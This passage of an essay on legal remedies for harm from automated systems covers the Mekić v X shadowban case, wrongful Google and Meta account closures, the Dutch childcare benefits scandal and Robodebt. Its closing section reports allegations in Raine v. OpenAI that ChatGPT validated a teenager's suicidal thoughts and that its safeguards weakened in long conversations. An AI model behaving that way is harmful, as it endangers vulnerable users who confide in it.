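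A court could award each user a reasonable fee for the use of their photos, similar to the royalty for the coal in *Livingstone v Rawyards Coal Co*. At $1 an image, the company with 100,000 unlawful images would owe $100,000, much more than $500 and much less than $50 million. This method suits people who would have agreed for a fee. It is harder to defend for those who would have refused at any price, and there may be many of them. When Everalbum finally offered all its users a choice about face recognition in the app, about a quarter of those who answered turned it off, even though Everalbum did not mention selling the technology to security firms in the question.

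If a company trains a model on material that its owners never agreed to provide, payment alone leaves that model in use. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books, but deleting models was not really at issue. IAPP's *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion* explains that the proposed terms had the company certify that it had not used the pirated libraries in any commercially released model.

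Deletion and compensation can be combined. Ring had to delete the algorithms it had developed from videos it should not have used, and the FTC sent more than $5.6 million of the settlement to about 117,000 customers. The recipients included people whose bedrooms a Ring employee may have watched, and the payments came to about $48 each.

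## Accounts wrongly restricted by automated moderation: Mekić v X

A platform can usually lift a restriction on an account just by changing a setting, whereas deleting a face recognition model can destroy years of work. The platform normally still has the account's posts, photographs and list of followers. The owner's loss depends mostly on how long the restriction lasts and what other people do in the meantime.

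In October 2023, X (formerly Twitter) hid the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and PhD student, after an automated system misclassified one of his posts. He sued without a lawyer, and the Court of Amsterdam (2024) awarded him $1.87.

### Six days out of the search results

Mekić had used the platform since 2008 and paid $9.68 a month for a Premium subscription. On 11 October 2023 he shared a news report about a proposed EU law against child sexual abuse, which critics said would lead to scanning the chats of hundreds of millions of people. X's software for detecting posts connected with child sexual exploitation apparently mistook his post for child sexual abuse material.

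| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 October 2023 | Other users tell Mekić that they can't find his account, and he writes to X |
| 15 October 2023 | He writes again and gets an automatic reply |
| 24 October 2023 | He files a claim under a simplified EU procedure for cross-border disputes worth up to €5,000 |
| 12 January 2024 | X's representative writes that the post did not break the rules and that X has lifted the restriction |
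| 5 July 2024 | The court gives judgment |

According to the judgment, X had lifted the restriction in October, but Mekić got no clear notice until the January letter, 91 days after he first complained.

While the restriction lasted, X did not suggest his name when people tried to mention him. It also left his posts out of search results and out of the timelines of people who did not follow him. Reducing an account's reach without telling its owner is usually called shadowbanning.

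X argued that it had not broken its contract, because the main features still worked and its terms let it suspend paid services at any time and for any reason. The court held that these terms were unfair to consumers, so X could not rely on them. It accepted that preventing the spread of child abuse material justifies intervention, but Mekić had not posted any.

Mekić calculated the $1.87 himself, as the subscription fee for the days of the restriction, and X did not dispute his method. The judgment does not give the number of days, but $9.68 over the 31 days of October is about 31 cents a day, so the award covers six days.

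This method values the time at the price of the service, not at what the service was worth to him. On 13 October, while X was hiding his account, the newspaper de Volkskrant published an article by Mekić accusing the European Commission of running a misleading advertising campaign. Had X not hidden his account, more people would have seen his post of that article in the week it was news. He claimed nothing for this lost readership, so the court had no reason to value it. The method also gives nothing to users with free accounts.

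The Court of Amsterdam awarded the $1.87 for breach of contract, so X would have owed it even without the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, nevertheless described it as the first award of damages under the DSA he knew of. The judge did find that X had violated the DSA by not giving Mekić proper reasons for restricting his account, but refused to declare this formally because Mekić now knew the reasons and had claimed no harm from the violation.

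The court's other orders involved larger sums. X had to give Mekić an effective way to contact it or pay €100 a day, up to €100,000. It also had to pay €162.43 towards his costs. *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024) also covers a parallel data protection case, in which X had to disclose more about how it had processed his data or pay €4,000 a day. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the court later upheld penalty payments against X.

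### A father's Google account

Early in 2021 a software engineer in San Francisco, whom reporters identified only as Mark, photographed his toddler's swollen penis for a doctor. His phone copied the pictures to Google Photos, where Google's software flagged them as child sexual abuse material. Google reported him, as US law requires, and closed his account two days after the upload. The Independent and Information Age describe what he lost:

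- his email, and the contact details of friends and colleagues;
- the photographs, videos and files he had stored with Google;
- his phone number, because he used Google's mobile service, Google Fi;
- access to other online accounts that relied on that number to check his identity.

The police investigated and found that no crime had occurred. They tried to tell Mark, but 9to5Google reported that they only had his Google Fi number, which no longer worked. He learned the result from a letter in December 2021, almost ten months after Google closed his account. He showed Google the police finding, but the company still refused to restore the account, according to the digital rights group EFF.

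Google defends its system in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, where it reported about 270,000 account suspensions in six months and an "incredibly low" rate of false positives. But it attributes that low rate to comparing files with material that people have already confirmed as abuse. A parent's new photograph won't match any of that material, so the software has to judge the picture itself, which is much harder. Even if only one suspension in 1,000 were wrong, about 270 people would wrongly lose their accounts every six months.

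Matching against known material can also hurt someone who has done nothing wrong. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes an app developer who uploaded a widely used AI training dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained abuse images. His report to a child safety organisation led to the dataset's removal, but he was locked out of his accounts for months.

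People in this position have little recourse under American law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from many claims over the content they publish or remove. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*, a federal appeals court held in October 2026 that Section 230 shielded Meta from a Canadian news site's claim that Meta broke their contract by closing the site's Facebook account.

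### Restoration under the Digital Services Act

A user in the EU has more rights. Four articles of the DSA matter most for restoring an account:

| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 17 | The platform must give clear and specific reasons for a restriction, including the facts behind it, any use of automation and the ways to challenge it |
| 20 | The platform must offer a free internal complaint system for at least six months, reverse unfounded decisions without undue delay, and not leave complaints to software alone |
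| 21 | The user can go to a certified outside dispute body, whose decision does not bind the platform |
| 54 | The user can seek compensation, under EU and national law, for loss caused by a breach of the act |

Article 54 covers only losses caused by a breach of the act, and a wrong decision is not always a breach. Suppose a platform closes a bakery's account by mistake, explains why, and reopens it two days after the bakery complains. The platform may have complied with Articles 17 and 20, even though the bakery lost two days of orders. The bakery could argue that the platform broke Article 14, which requires platforms to apply their terms diligently and proportionately, or it could sue under its contract, as Mekić did.

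Even where the breach is clear, it must have caused the loss. If X had sent Mekić proper reasons on the first day, his account would still have been hidden until somebody reviewed it. A missing explanation causes loss mainly by delaying the appeal.

Critics also object to Article 17 itself. The technology blog Techdirt argues that the provision takes away a useful tool against trolls, who may keep posting to nobody if they don't know that the platform has hidden them. Once a platform explains the restriction, a troll can open another account. This is a real drawback, but without an explanation, people hidden by mistake may also keep posting to nobody. Mekić could complain on 13 October only because other users had noticed the restriction.

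### How often platforms reverse their decisions

Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rate was higher in the second half of 2025. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* combines the largest platforms' reports for that period and finds that they fully or partly reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million appealed decisions. TikTok reversed 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%.

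These are not error rates for all moderation, since people are more likely to appeal when they think the platform is wrong. Most of the decisions also concern single posts or products for sale, and a seller waiting for one listing to return is much better off than one whose whole account is closed.

Very few users go on to an outside body. Maynard counted 7,770 decisions by such bodies in the same six months, and 85.5% went against the platform. Judging by the records of one large body, default decisions may explain this high rate better than poor judgement by the platforms. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72% of them the platform never supplied the disputed content, so the centre decided for the user by default. Where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

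The results for closed accounts are much worse:

| Requests about account suspensions | Number |
|---|---|
| Received by March 2026 | More than 14,000 |
| Within the centre's remit | More than 5,000 |
| Decided after reviewing the content | Fewer than 150 |
| Share of those reviewed that went against the platform | 35% |

A default decision formally favours the user but does not find that the closure was wrong, and the platform can ignore it. The centre does not get consistent information on whether platforms carry out its decisions. The 35% figure is also a reason to treat the complaints with caution, since the platform was right in most of the few cases that could be checked.

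Cases at Appeals Centre Europe take 65 days on average, ranging from two weeks to three months. A Czech photographer who complained in December 2025 about Facebook's removal of an artistic nude got the picture back in March 2026. The centre does not take cases about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so a European in Mark's position could not use it.

### Complaints about Meta

One of the most common complaints about Meta is that it falsely accuses users of child sexual exploitation. The BBC's *Instagram wrongly says some users breached child sex abuse rules* (2025) describes a man it calls David, whose Instagram account Meta had banned. Meta sent templated replies to his questions. After the BBC raised his case on 3 July 2025, Meta restored his account within hours and apologized. CTV News reported that more than 500 people eventually contacted the BBC about such bans.

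In March 2026, Meta said it would give AI a larger role in judging accounts and handling appeals. That month it flagged Camille Hanson's Facebook and Instagram accounts for breaking its rules on fraud. Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers, appealed and lost a week later. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that more than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking for explanations and human review.

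Meta replies that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also says its older tools banned the five accounts the New York Times asked about. These may be good reasons to use AI for the first decision, but they are not evidence of how well Meta corrects the mistakes that remain. If staff would have wrongly closed 1,000 accounts, the new tools would still wrongly close 870. Meta has said that people will remain central to the most critical decisions, such as appeals against account closures. It did not answer when Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, asked whether a human was guaranteed to oversee each appeal.

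The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, took its first case about a closed account in 2026. It agreed with the closure because the user had threatened a journalist. But the Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) also describes more than 750 public comments, largely from users who did not understand or accept the reasons for their bans. Many could not appeal or download their content. Some had paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that promises human support, and still got no useful help.

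People who write to journalists or the board are not a representative sample, and some may have broken the rules. Still, the speed with which Meta restored David's account suggests that the delay came from getting someone to look at the case, not from its difficulty. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram do not seem to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Meta denies breaking the DSA.

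### Losses that grow while an account is closed

A platform could reasonably argue that quick reinstatement is enough. Any system that checks millions of accounts will make mistakes, and a restored account usually comes back with its posts and followers. If platforms had to compensate every user they restricted by mistake, they might restrict fewer harmful accounts. The argument is convincing for a closure of a few hours, because the remaining loss is usually tiny and would cost more to assess than it was worth.

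The argument gets weaker with every week. Suppose a dress shop makes $50 a day in profit from customers who find it through its account. For each week that the account is closed, 5% of the remaining customers switch to other shops, and the shop replaces them only 100 days after the account reopens. If the closure lasts *d* days, the shop loses:

50 × d + 50 × 100 × (1 − 0.95^(d/7))

The first part is the profit the shop lost during the closure, and the second is the profit it keeps losing after it gets the account back. The last column shows what the shop would receive if a court refunded a subscription at Mekić's rate.

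| Length of closure | Lost during the closure | Lost afterwards | Subscription refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $50 | $37 | $0.31 |
| 6 days | $300 | $215 | $1.87 |
| 65 days | $3,250 | $1,895 | $20.30 |

After 65 days, the average wait at Appeals Centre Europe, the shop has lost 38% of these customers. Reopening the account stops the first loss at once but does nothing about the second. A real shop's losses would also depend on timing. A florist locked out in the week before Valentine's Day may lose more in that week than in the following two months.

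PRAZZLE Arts, a Hamburg-based platform for artists, suffered this kind of lasting loss. Its founder told Ströbele Romero that after Meta took down the platform's Instagram page, festivals that worked with it began to doubt its stability, and some partners stopped replying. Meta permanently disabled the account a few months later. Restoring the page would not necessarily bring the festivals back.

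Closing one account can also close others linked to it. Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, lost the Instagram accounts of a podcast and an equipment rental service because Meta had taken down the linked Facebook account. His podcast partner and the people who rented the equipment had no part in whatever Meta objected to.

Delay can make restoration impossible. Meta told Hanson that it would permanently delete all her information. If she won an appeal after that, she might get back an empty account. Platforms could avoid this by keeping the data until all appeals have ended, much as Railway now delays the deletion of its customers' volumes. They could also let people download everything except the disputed files, which would have saved most of Mark's photographs and contacts.

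The stigma of an accusation lasts longest. David told the BBC that he lost sleep, felt isolated and struggled to discuss the ban with family or colleagues. Meta apologised to him privately when it reinstated him, but a private apology would not reach anyone who had heard about the accusation. A better remedy would include a letter he could show to others, stating that he had broken no rule, and a correction to any authority that had received a report. Neither would undo the weeks he spent under suspicion, and a platform cannot make the police forget his name. A state that makes a false accusation can also take a family's money.

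## Repaying families after automated fraud scoring: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used an automated risk model to help it choose which parents to check, and it took back years of childcare benefit from parents it wrongly treated as fraudsters. Some of these families lost their homes, and some lost their children to foster care. Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge of the recovery scheme, reports in *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) that the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims by the end of 2025. The scheme repays money, cancels debts and tries to help families rebuild their lives.

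### How the model chose whom to check

Working parents can claim a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs, or nearly all of them if their income is low. The tax authority pays it in advance, based on the parents' estimates of their income and childcare hours, and works out the exact amount later. Even honest claims therefore often need correcting.

In 2013 the authority began using a risk classification model to pick out applications likely to contain errors. The self-learning model used examples of correct and incorrect applications to identify which features were associated with mistakes, rather than following rules written by an official. It gave each application a risk score, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials were not told why an application had scored highly.

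The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that between March 2016 and October 2018 the model's data included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and ruled that this was discriminatory. Low income also raised the score, according to official documents that Dutch journalists published in 2021.

Such a model can also reproduce officials' earlier suspicions. Suppose two groups of parents each submit 1,000 applications, and 5% of each group's applications contain mistakes. Officials check 400 applications from the first group and 100 from the second, so they find 20 mistakes and five. If the model counts every unchecked application as correct, it will rate the first group as four times as risky as the second. It is unclear how much this affected the Dutch model.

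A high score led to a check but did not itself create a debt. What happened next depended on the law and the officials.

### How a small mistake became a large debt

During a check, officials could stop the benefit and ask for proof of payment. The authority read the law as all-or-nothing, so parents who could not prove they had paid their whole share of the childcare costs lost their right to the benefit for the entire year.

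For example, a mother receives €14,000 towards childcare that costs €15,800. She has to pay the other €1,800 herself but can prove only €1,500. Under the all-or-nothing reading, she has to repay the full €14,000. A proportional rule would reduce her benefit by the share of the total cost she cannot prove (€300 of €15,800), so she would owe about €266.

The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted the strict reading for years and abandoned it only in October 2019.

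Officials made the harm worse through choices that were not required by the model or the law. In 2014 a fraud team stopped the benefits of about 300 families because it suspected the childminding agency they all used. The authority also labelled many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused them an affordable payment plan as a result. It collected debts by withholding other benefits, such as help with rent.

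The model probably had more effect on who was harmed than on the size of the harm. It directed checks at people with low incomes, so the largest demands went to those least able to pay them. Even without the model, the strict rule would have ruined parents whom officials selected in other ways, and some families were already repaying large sums before 2013. Under a proportional rule, most parents the model selected would have faced an unpleasant check and perhaps a small bill.

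There seems to be no reliable count of how many recognised victims the model selected. This hardly affects the parents' claims, because the state was responsible for the model, the law and the officials. The count would be very important if a private company had supplied the model and wanted to limit its own liability.

In December 2020, a parliamentary committee blamed all branches of the state in its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"). The government resigned the following month. According to Palmen, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had ruled on 31 parents' complaints by the end of 2025 and found indirect discrimination in 27, direct discrimination in one and no discrimination in three. These rulings concern the authority's treatment of the parents as well as the model.

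### The steps of the recovery scheme

A parent goes through the scheme roughly as follows:

1. The parent applies. The deadline was the end of 2023, and 69,577 people did so.
2. Officials make a quick first check. If it shows that the parent is a victim, the state pays €30,000.
3. A case handler goes through each year in detail and listens to the parent's account. If the parent is owed more than €30,000, the state pays the difference.
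4. Public bodies cancel the parent's old debts to them, and the state pays off certain arrears to private creditors.
5. A parent whose losses were greater can claim for additional damage.
6. Children and former partners receive separate payments, and the family can ask its municipality for help with money, housing, health, family life and work.

The calculation in the third step starts with the benefit that the parent wrongly lost. The state adds 25% of that amount for other financial losses, and €500 for distress for every half-year from the first bad news to the date of the decision. The average came to €40,418, but 26,532 parents received only the €30,000 minimum.

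The fourth step is meant to stop the compensation from going straight to creditors. By the end of 2025, public bodies had cancelled about €1.06 billion in debts from before 2021, and the state had paid private creditors €215.8 million. The state generally takes over only arrears that had fallen due, not whole loans, and it takes over a loan from a friend or relative only if there is a court judgment or a notarial deed. Parents who paid off their arrears before the compensation arrived usually cannot get that money back through this step, so those who went without to pay their bills can end up worse off than parents who left them unpaid.

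Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *De Staat moet de kinderalimentatieschuld van een toeslagengedupeerde volledig overnemen* (2026) describes a father who owed €115,129.53 in child support. A lower court required the state to take over €12,361.53 of the debt, but the Council of State required it to take over the full amount.

For additional damage, parents could originally go only to the Committee on Actual Damage, which assesses each case individually. They can now also choose between two settlement routes. The Foundation for Equal Recovery (SGH), founded by Princess Laurentien, helps parents tell their story and turns it into a list of losses. MijnHerstel ("my recovery"), which the government opened in December 2025, lets parents submit such a list online. Both use the same standard amounts. 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)*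 (2026) reports that settlements through MijnHerstel accelerated in the first half of 2026.

### A family that lost its income and its flat

Nadia's case is a composite that uses real rules and invented amounts. She is a single mother in Rotterdam who worked as a care assistant. In March 2015 the tax authority began reclaiming €26,000 in childcare benefit, which she repaid over the next five years. Without childcare she had to give up her job. She fell behind on her mortgage, and in 2017 the bank sold her flat.

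The state paid her €30,000 in 2021 and finished the full assessment in March 2024, nine years after the first letter. Leaving out interest, she was owed:

€26,000 + 25% × €26,000 + 18 × €500 = €41,500

She therefore received another €11,500.

| What the family lost | What the scheme gives | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| €26,000 in childcare benefit | The full amount | Nothing, if the interest is adequate |
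| €6,000 in tax and student debt | Cancellation | Nothing |
| €9,000 in arrears to private creditors | Payment to the creditors | Years of reminders and bailiffs |
| €4,000 borrowed from her sister without a deed | Nothing under the debt rules | She repays it from her compensation |
| €35,000 in wages over five years | €6,500, and more if she claims additional damage | Up to €28,500, and any promotion she missed |
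| The flat | Money, if she claims additional damage | The home itself, and the rise in house prices if the award does not cover it |
| Nine years of strain | €9,000 | Whatever €1,000 a year does not make up for |
| Her children's years in poverty | €10,000 for the older child and €6,000 for the younger | The childhood they would have had |

The scheme works best where the authority took money or created a debt, because it can repay the same amount or delete the debt from its books. Her lost wages are harder to restore because nobody took a fixed sum from her. The flat is harder still. Enough money would buy another one, but perhaps not on the same street or near the children's old school. The children's payments are mostly ends-displacing compensation, in Goodin's terms, because money cannot undo what they went through at nine, when bailiffs came to their home.

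Restoration in kind is occasionally possible. The scheme helps parents who moved abroad return to the Netherlands, and Palmen notes that some housing associations are willing to restore the time these parents had spent on the waiting list for social housing. This often puts the family near the top of the list. By the end of 2025, 185 parents or families had returned with the scheme's help.

### Eleven years in a foster family

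EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) describes the case of Jürgen and Gerda Deceuninck, who had two small daughters when the scandal put them in serious financial trouble. The authorities placed the girls, Zoë and Nora, with a foster family, supposedly until their parents had sorted out their affairs. Nora was three months old when she left home. The girls rarely saw their parents, and the visits were often in an office where the four could play together.

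The parents regained custody after the scandal became public and after many legal proceedings. Zoë came home in 2025, after ten years and nine months, and Nora in the summer of 2026, after eleven years and nine months. Their father described this as "time you can never get back."

A family court can reverse the order that removed a child, but it cannot give back the years apart, and a child taken as a baby may be 12 by the time they return. Going home may also harm the child. Nora and Zoë had built a life with their foster family, and some children would lose the only parents they remember if they were moved suddenly. As with Quoine's cancelled trades, restoring one person's earlier position can take something from another, and here the child who loses something may also be a victim.

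Unlike the Deceuninck girls, most children removed from affected parents have not returned. EenVandaag reports that courts have removed more than 3,500 of these children since 2005, and that an estimated 5% have returned. Many families hoped that a state commission on child removals, led by Mariëtte Hamer, would reopen their files and establish whether the scandal had caused the removal. For now the commission is giving only a general judgment. State Secretary Claudia van Bruggen says she has not made a final decision about individual reviews.

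The families want more than money from such a review. Jürgen said his daughters had asked whether it was their fault. An independent account of what happened could help answer that question, even if it came too late to change where they grew up.

### How a life would have gone

To compensate Nadia or the Deceunincks fully, somebody would have to work out how their lives would have gone otherwise. The lamp shop could estimate its lost sales from earlier afternoons, but a family has no comparable earlier period from which to estimate what it lost over ten years.

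It is hard to establish which child removals the scandal caused. In 2022 Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar unaffected ones and found no sign that the scandal had increased the use of child protection measures overall. Critics questioned the comparison, and even if the scandal made no difference to most families, it may have been decisive for one that was barely coping. But the finding means that a court cannot simply assume that the tax authority caused all 3,500 removals.

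Nadia has a similar problem with her career. Suppose she says that she would have trained as a nurse and earned an extra €6,000 a year for ten years. On the evidence, there was a 40% chance that she would have qualified. There are at least three ways to value this:

- A court that asks only what was more likely than not awards nothing, because 40% is less than half.
- A court that compensates her for the lost chance awards 40% of €60,000, or €24,000. Dutch courts sometimes do this.
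- A scheme with standard amounts pays a fixed sum to everyone who lost a job, without asking what they would have become.

Nobody will ever know whether Nadia would have qualified. If she would have, all three may give her too little. If not, the second and perhaps the third pay her for a loss she never suffered.

Evidence also disappears over time, and people who have lost their homes have often lost their papers. In an SGH newsletter, board member Dirk Kiers says the foundation's method costs more than planned, partly because the ministry wants so many documents to prove the damage. Requiring receipts is awkward because these families' troubles often began with a missing receipt, but a scheme that requires no evidence will pay people who lost nothing.

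The tax authority had its own evidence, a database of the post it had sent and received. Such records might show, for instance, whether a parent ever received the letter that asked for proof. Government auditors examined the database, and Palmen reports that it proved reliable. The recovery organisation had not used it, which she accepts may affect the lawfulness of the operation.

In November 2026 the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected mother, as Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports. The mother had faced large repayment demands in 2007 and from 2011 to 2017. The state had compensated her, and it argued that her children had already received their payment under the scheme. The court held that the benefit rules protect the parent who applies, so breaking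 them did not by itself make the state liable to the children. But it found that the state must also consider children's interests in its decisions and had not done so sufficiently. The state could have foreseen that eight years of demands would ruin the family on whose income the children depended.

The court said it did not yet have enough information to determine what the children had lost. It will hold a hearing on the next steps, and it urged both sides to settle. Van Arendonk (2026) notes in *Rechter oordeelt* that this is an interim judgment, and the court stressed that it does not apply to every affected child. If it stands, it will still undermine the scheme's approach to children, who can currently seek additional compensation only through their parents. On 3 December, MPs van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, asked the government about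 the ruling.

### A quick sum or an exact award

In December 2020, when many parents urgently needed money, the government promised each victim a flat €30,000. Officials had to decide only whether someone was a victim, and by the end of 2025 they had made 43,301 payments of at least that amount. Over the same period, only 3,348 parents received compensation for additional damage.

The flat payment of €30,000 is far too little for people with large losses. After its pilot phase, SGH agreed 1,411 settlements, about two thirds of them worth more than €60,000 on top of the earlier compensation. In a smaller route in which lawyers negotiated with the state, the median was €74,480. Parents with heavy losses are more likely to claim, so these figures are weak evidence of what the average victim lost.

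The flat sum was also reportedly paid to many parents who did not qualify for it. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) describes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which drew on seven people who had worked closely on the assessments. They say the ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, nearly half of the total. At €30,000 each, this would have cost at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians reportedly ignored internal warnings, and help for genuine victims took longer as a result. The ministry will not reclaim the money.

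The NRC figure is an estimate by insiders, not the result of an audit. The quick check also seems to have wrongly rejected parents, since about 14,740 failed it but were recognised as victims after the full assessment. The quick check may have missed many victims, the full assessment may have been too generous, or both.

There is a good argument for being generous, because wrongly rejecting a victim means the state disbelieves the same person twice, which is worse than overpaying someone else by €30,000. The argument is weaker when overpayments delay help for the people with the greatest losses. The state would probably have served those people better by making a smaller emergency payment to everyone with a plausible claim, then returning the exact amount of lost benefit and starting early on the worst cases.

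The delays are now the main complaint. *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Moinat, 2026), an MP's written question, cites a report in the newspaper Trouw that parents wait 180 days before SGH starts on their claim. SGH completes about 300 cases a month, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Palmen says it must complete at least 675 a month for every entitled parent to receive an offer by the end of 2027. At the September pace, about 5,600 parents would still be waiting then, and the last would get an offer in mid-2029.

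Parents can also object to a decision, and 8,703 of their 19,903 objections were still open at the end of 2025. The state has paid €59 million in penalties for deciding too late. On average, parents rated the full assessment 7.1 out of 10 and their case handlers 8.2, but only a minority of those who had been through an objection felt the final decision did justice to their situation.

According to official answers published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate (2026; also available on berthub.eu), the repayment operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025 and should need no more than €11.6 billion in total. That total is about €265,000 for each recognised parent, but it also covers cancelled debts, payments to more than 115,000 children and a staff of nearly 1,900.

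In 2025 an official committee led by Chris van Dam found that families who had lost control of their affairs needed an approach outside the standard process. By the end of that year, about 60 families had received this more intensive help. *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026) describes a bill from October 2026 that would set clearer steps and deadlines for municipal support and give parents abroad the same terms. The government does not claim that these measures complete the restoration. A letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, says that it is ultimately up to the victims to pick up their lives again with the support on offer.

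### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused similar harm without machine learning. From 2015 to 2019, the government used a simple calculation to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It divided a person's annual income from tax records by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight.

Averaging annual income over fortnights goes wrong whenever income is uneven. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income while unemployed. Her annual income is A$26,000, so the calculation gives A$1,000 for every fortnight and makes it look as if she hid A$13,000. Unless she can find old payslips to disprove it, she receives a debt notice.

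The Australian government conceded in a court case in November 2019 that such a debt was unlawful. In May 2020 it promised to repay about A$721 million for 470,000 debts. Repayment was fairly easy because the government knew how much it had taken from each person. A later class action settlement added A$112 million, which lawyers divided according to how much people had paid and how long the government had kept it. These payments were therefore similar to interest, and did little for someone who had sold a car or fallen ill from worry.

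In 2023, a royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and said it had made many people feel like criminals. The commission's evidence about what senior officials knew helped lawyers reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that the settlement was approved in June 2026 and put the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion.

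Compensation for about 125,000 robodebt victims is to be exempt from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. If they share the A$475 million, they will receive about A$3,800 each on average, before any deduction for the company that financed the lawsuit. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reported in August that this company had appealed over its share. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) lists the exemption as passed in September. The exemption prevents the state from cutting victims' benefits when they receive compensation for the state's mistake.

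Australia first returned the losses that were certain and argued about the rest for another five years, whereas the Netherlands paid a large flat sum early, before it knew what most parents had lost. Australia's approach avoids overpaying people, but it leaves those with the worst losses waiting, and A$3,800 would not replace a lost home or career.

The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, doubted that any scheme could compensate people individually, because Robodebt had affected them in so many ways. She thought the government should spend the money on higher welfare payments instead. That would help many people in need but give nothing to victims who no longer claim benefits. Two mothers told her commission about sons who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

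## Harms that cannot be reversed: a death and fabricated sexual images

The Dutch state could return some children to their parents, but no court can return a child who has died or make people forget a fabricated sexual image they have seen. American courts are hearing lawsuits against AI companies over both kinds of harm, and they may have to decide what a company owes when restoration is impossible.

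### The Raine family's lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in Teen's Suicide* (2025), his parents say that he had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months and that it validated his suicidal thoughts. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* contains seven claims:

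- two for strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, over ChatGPT's design and the lack of warnings;
- two for negligence on the same grounds;
- one under California's Unfair Competition Law;
- one for wrongful death, which covers the parents' own losses;
- a survival action, the claim Adam could have brought himself if he had lived.

The Raines argue that OpenAI could have prevented the death. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes their claim that the company had the technology to identify and stop dangerous conversations and already used it to block requests for copyrighted material.

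OpenAI first said it was saddened by Adam's death and that ChatGPT directs people to crisis helplines, but admitted that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. In its formal answer in November 2025, it denied causing the death. It said ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk before he began using it, and that he had broken its terms of use.

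The argument about the terms is probably the weakest, since minors can usually cancel their contracts under California law. Causation is a harder question. American courts have often treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the link between someone else's carelessness and the death, but they make exceptions. The Raines have to persuade a jury that ChatGPT was a substantial cause, though it need not be the only one, and Adam cannot testify about what he would have done without it.

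The parents are seeking unspecified damages and a court order requiring safeguards such as age verification for all users, according to Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen's Suicide*. Other families have since brought similar cases. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on 1 December 2026 that families in San Francisco did not yet know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

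### What wrongful-death law pays for

If the Raines win, California law will compensate them for some of their losses and ignore others:

| Loss | Does California law pay for it? |
|---|---|
| Funeral costs | Yes |
| Money and practical help the child would have given his parents | Yes, though the sum is usually small for a teenager |
| The child's love, companionship and moral support | Yes, and the jury decides how much |
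| The parents' grief | No |
| The parents' shock | Only if they were present and aware of what was happening |
| The child's suffering before death | Yes, in a survival action, under a temporary rule that began in 2022 |
| The life the child would have had | No |

The rule on shock comes from *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989), in which a car hit a boy while his mother was nearby. She neither saw nor heard the accident, so she could not claim for her own distress. Most parents whose child dies by suicide would fail the same test.

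Jurors have to decide how much money to award for lost companionship while disregarding grief, though few parents could separate the two. Under the standard jury instructions, there is no fixed standard for the amount. England instead has a fixed sum for bereavement, which the government set at £15,120 in 2020. Parents don't have to prove how much they loved their child to receive it, but it doesn't measure what they lost.

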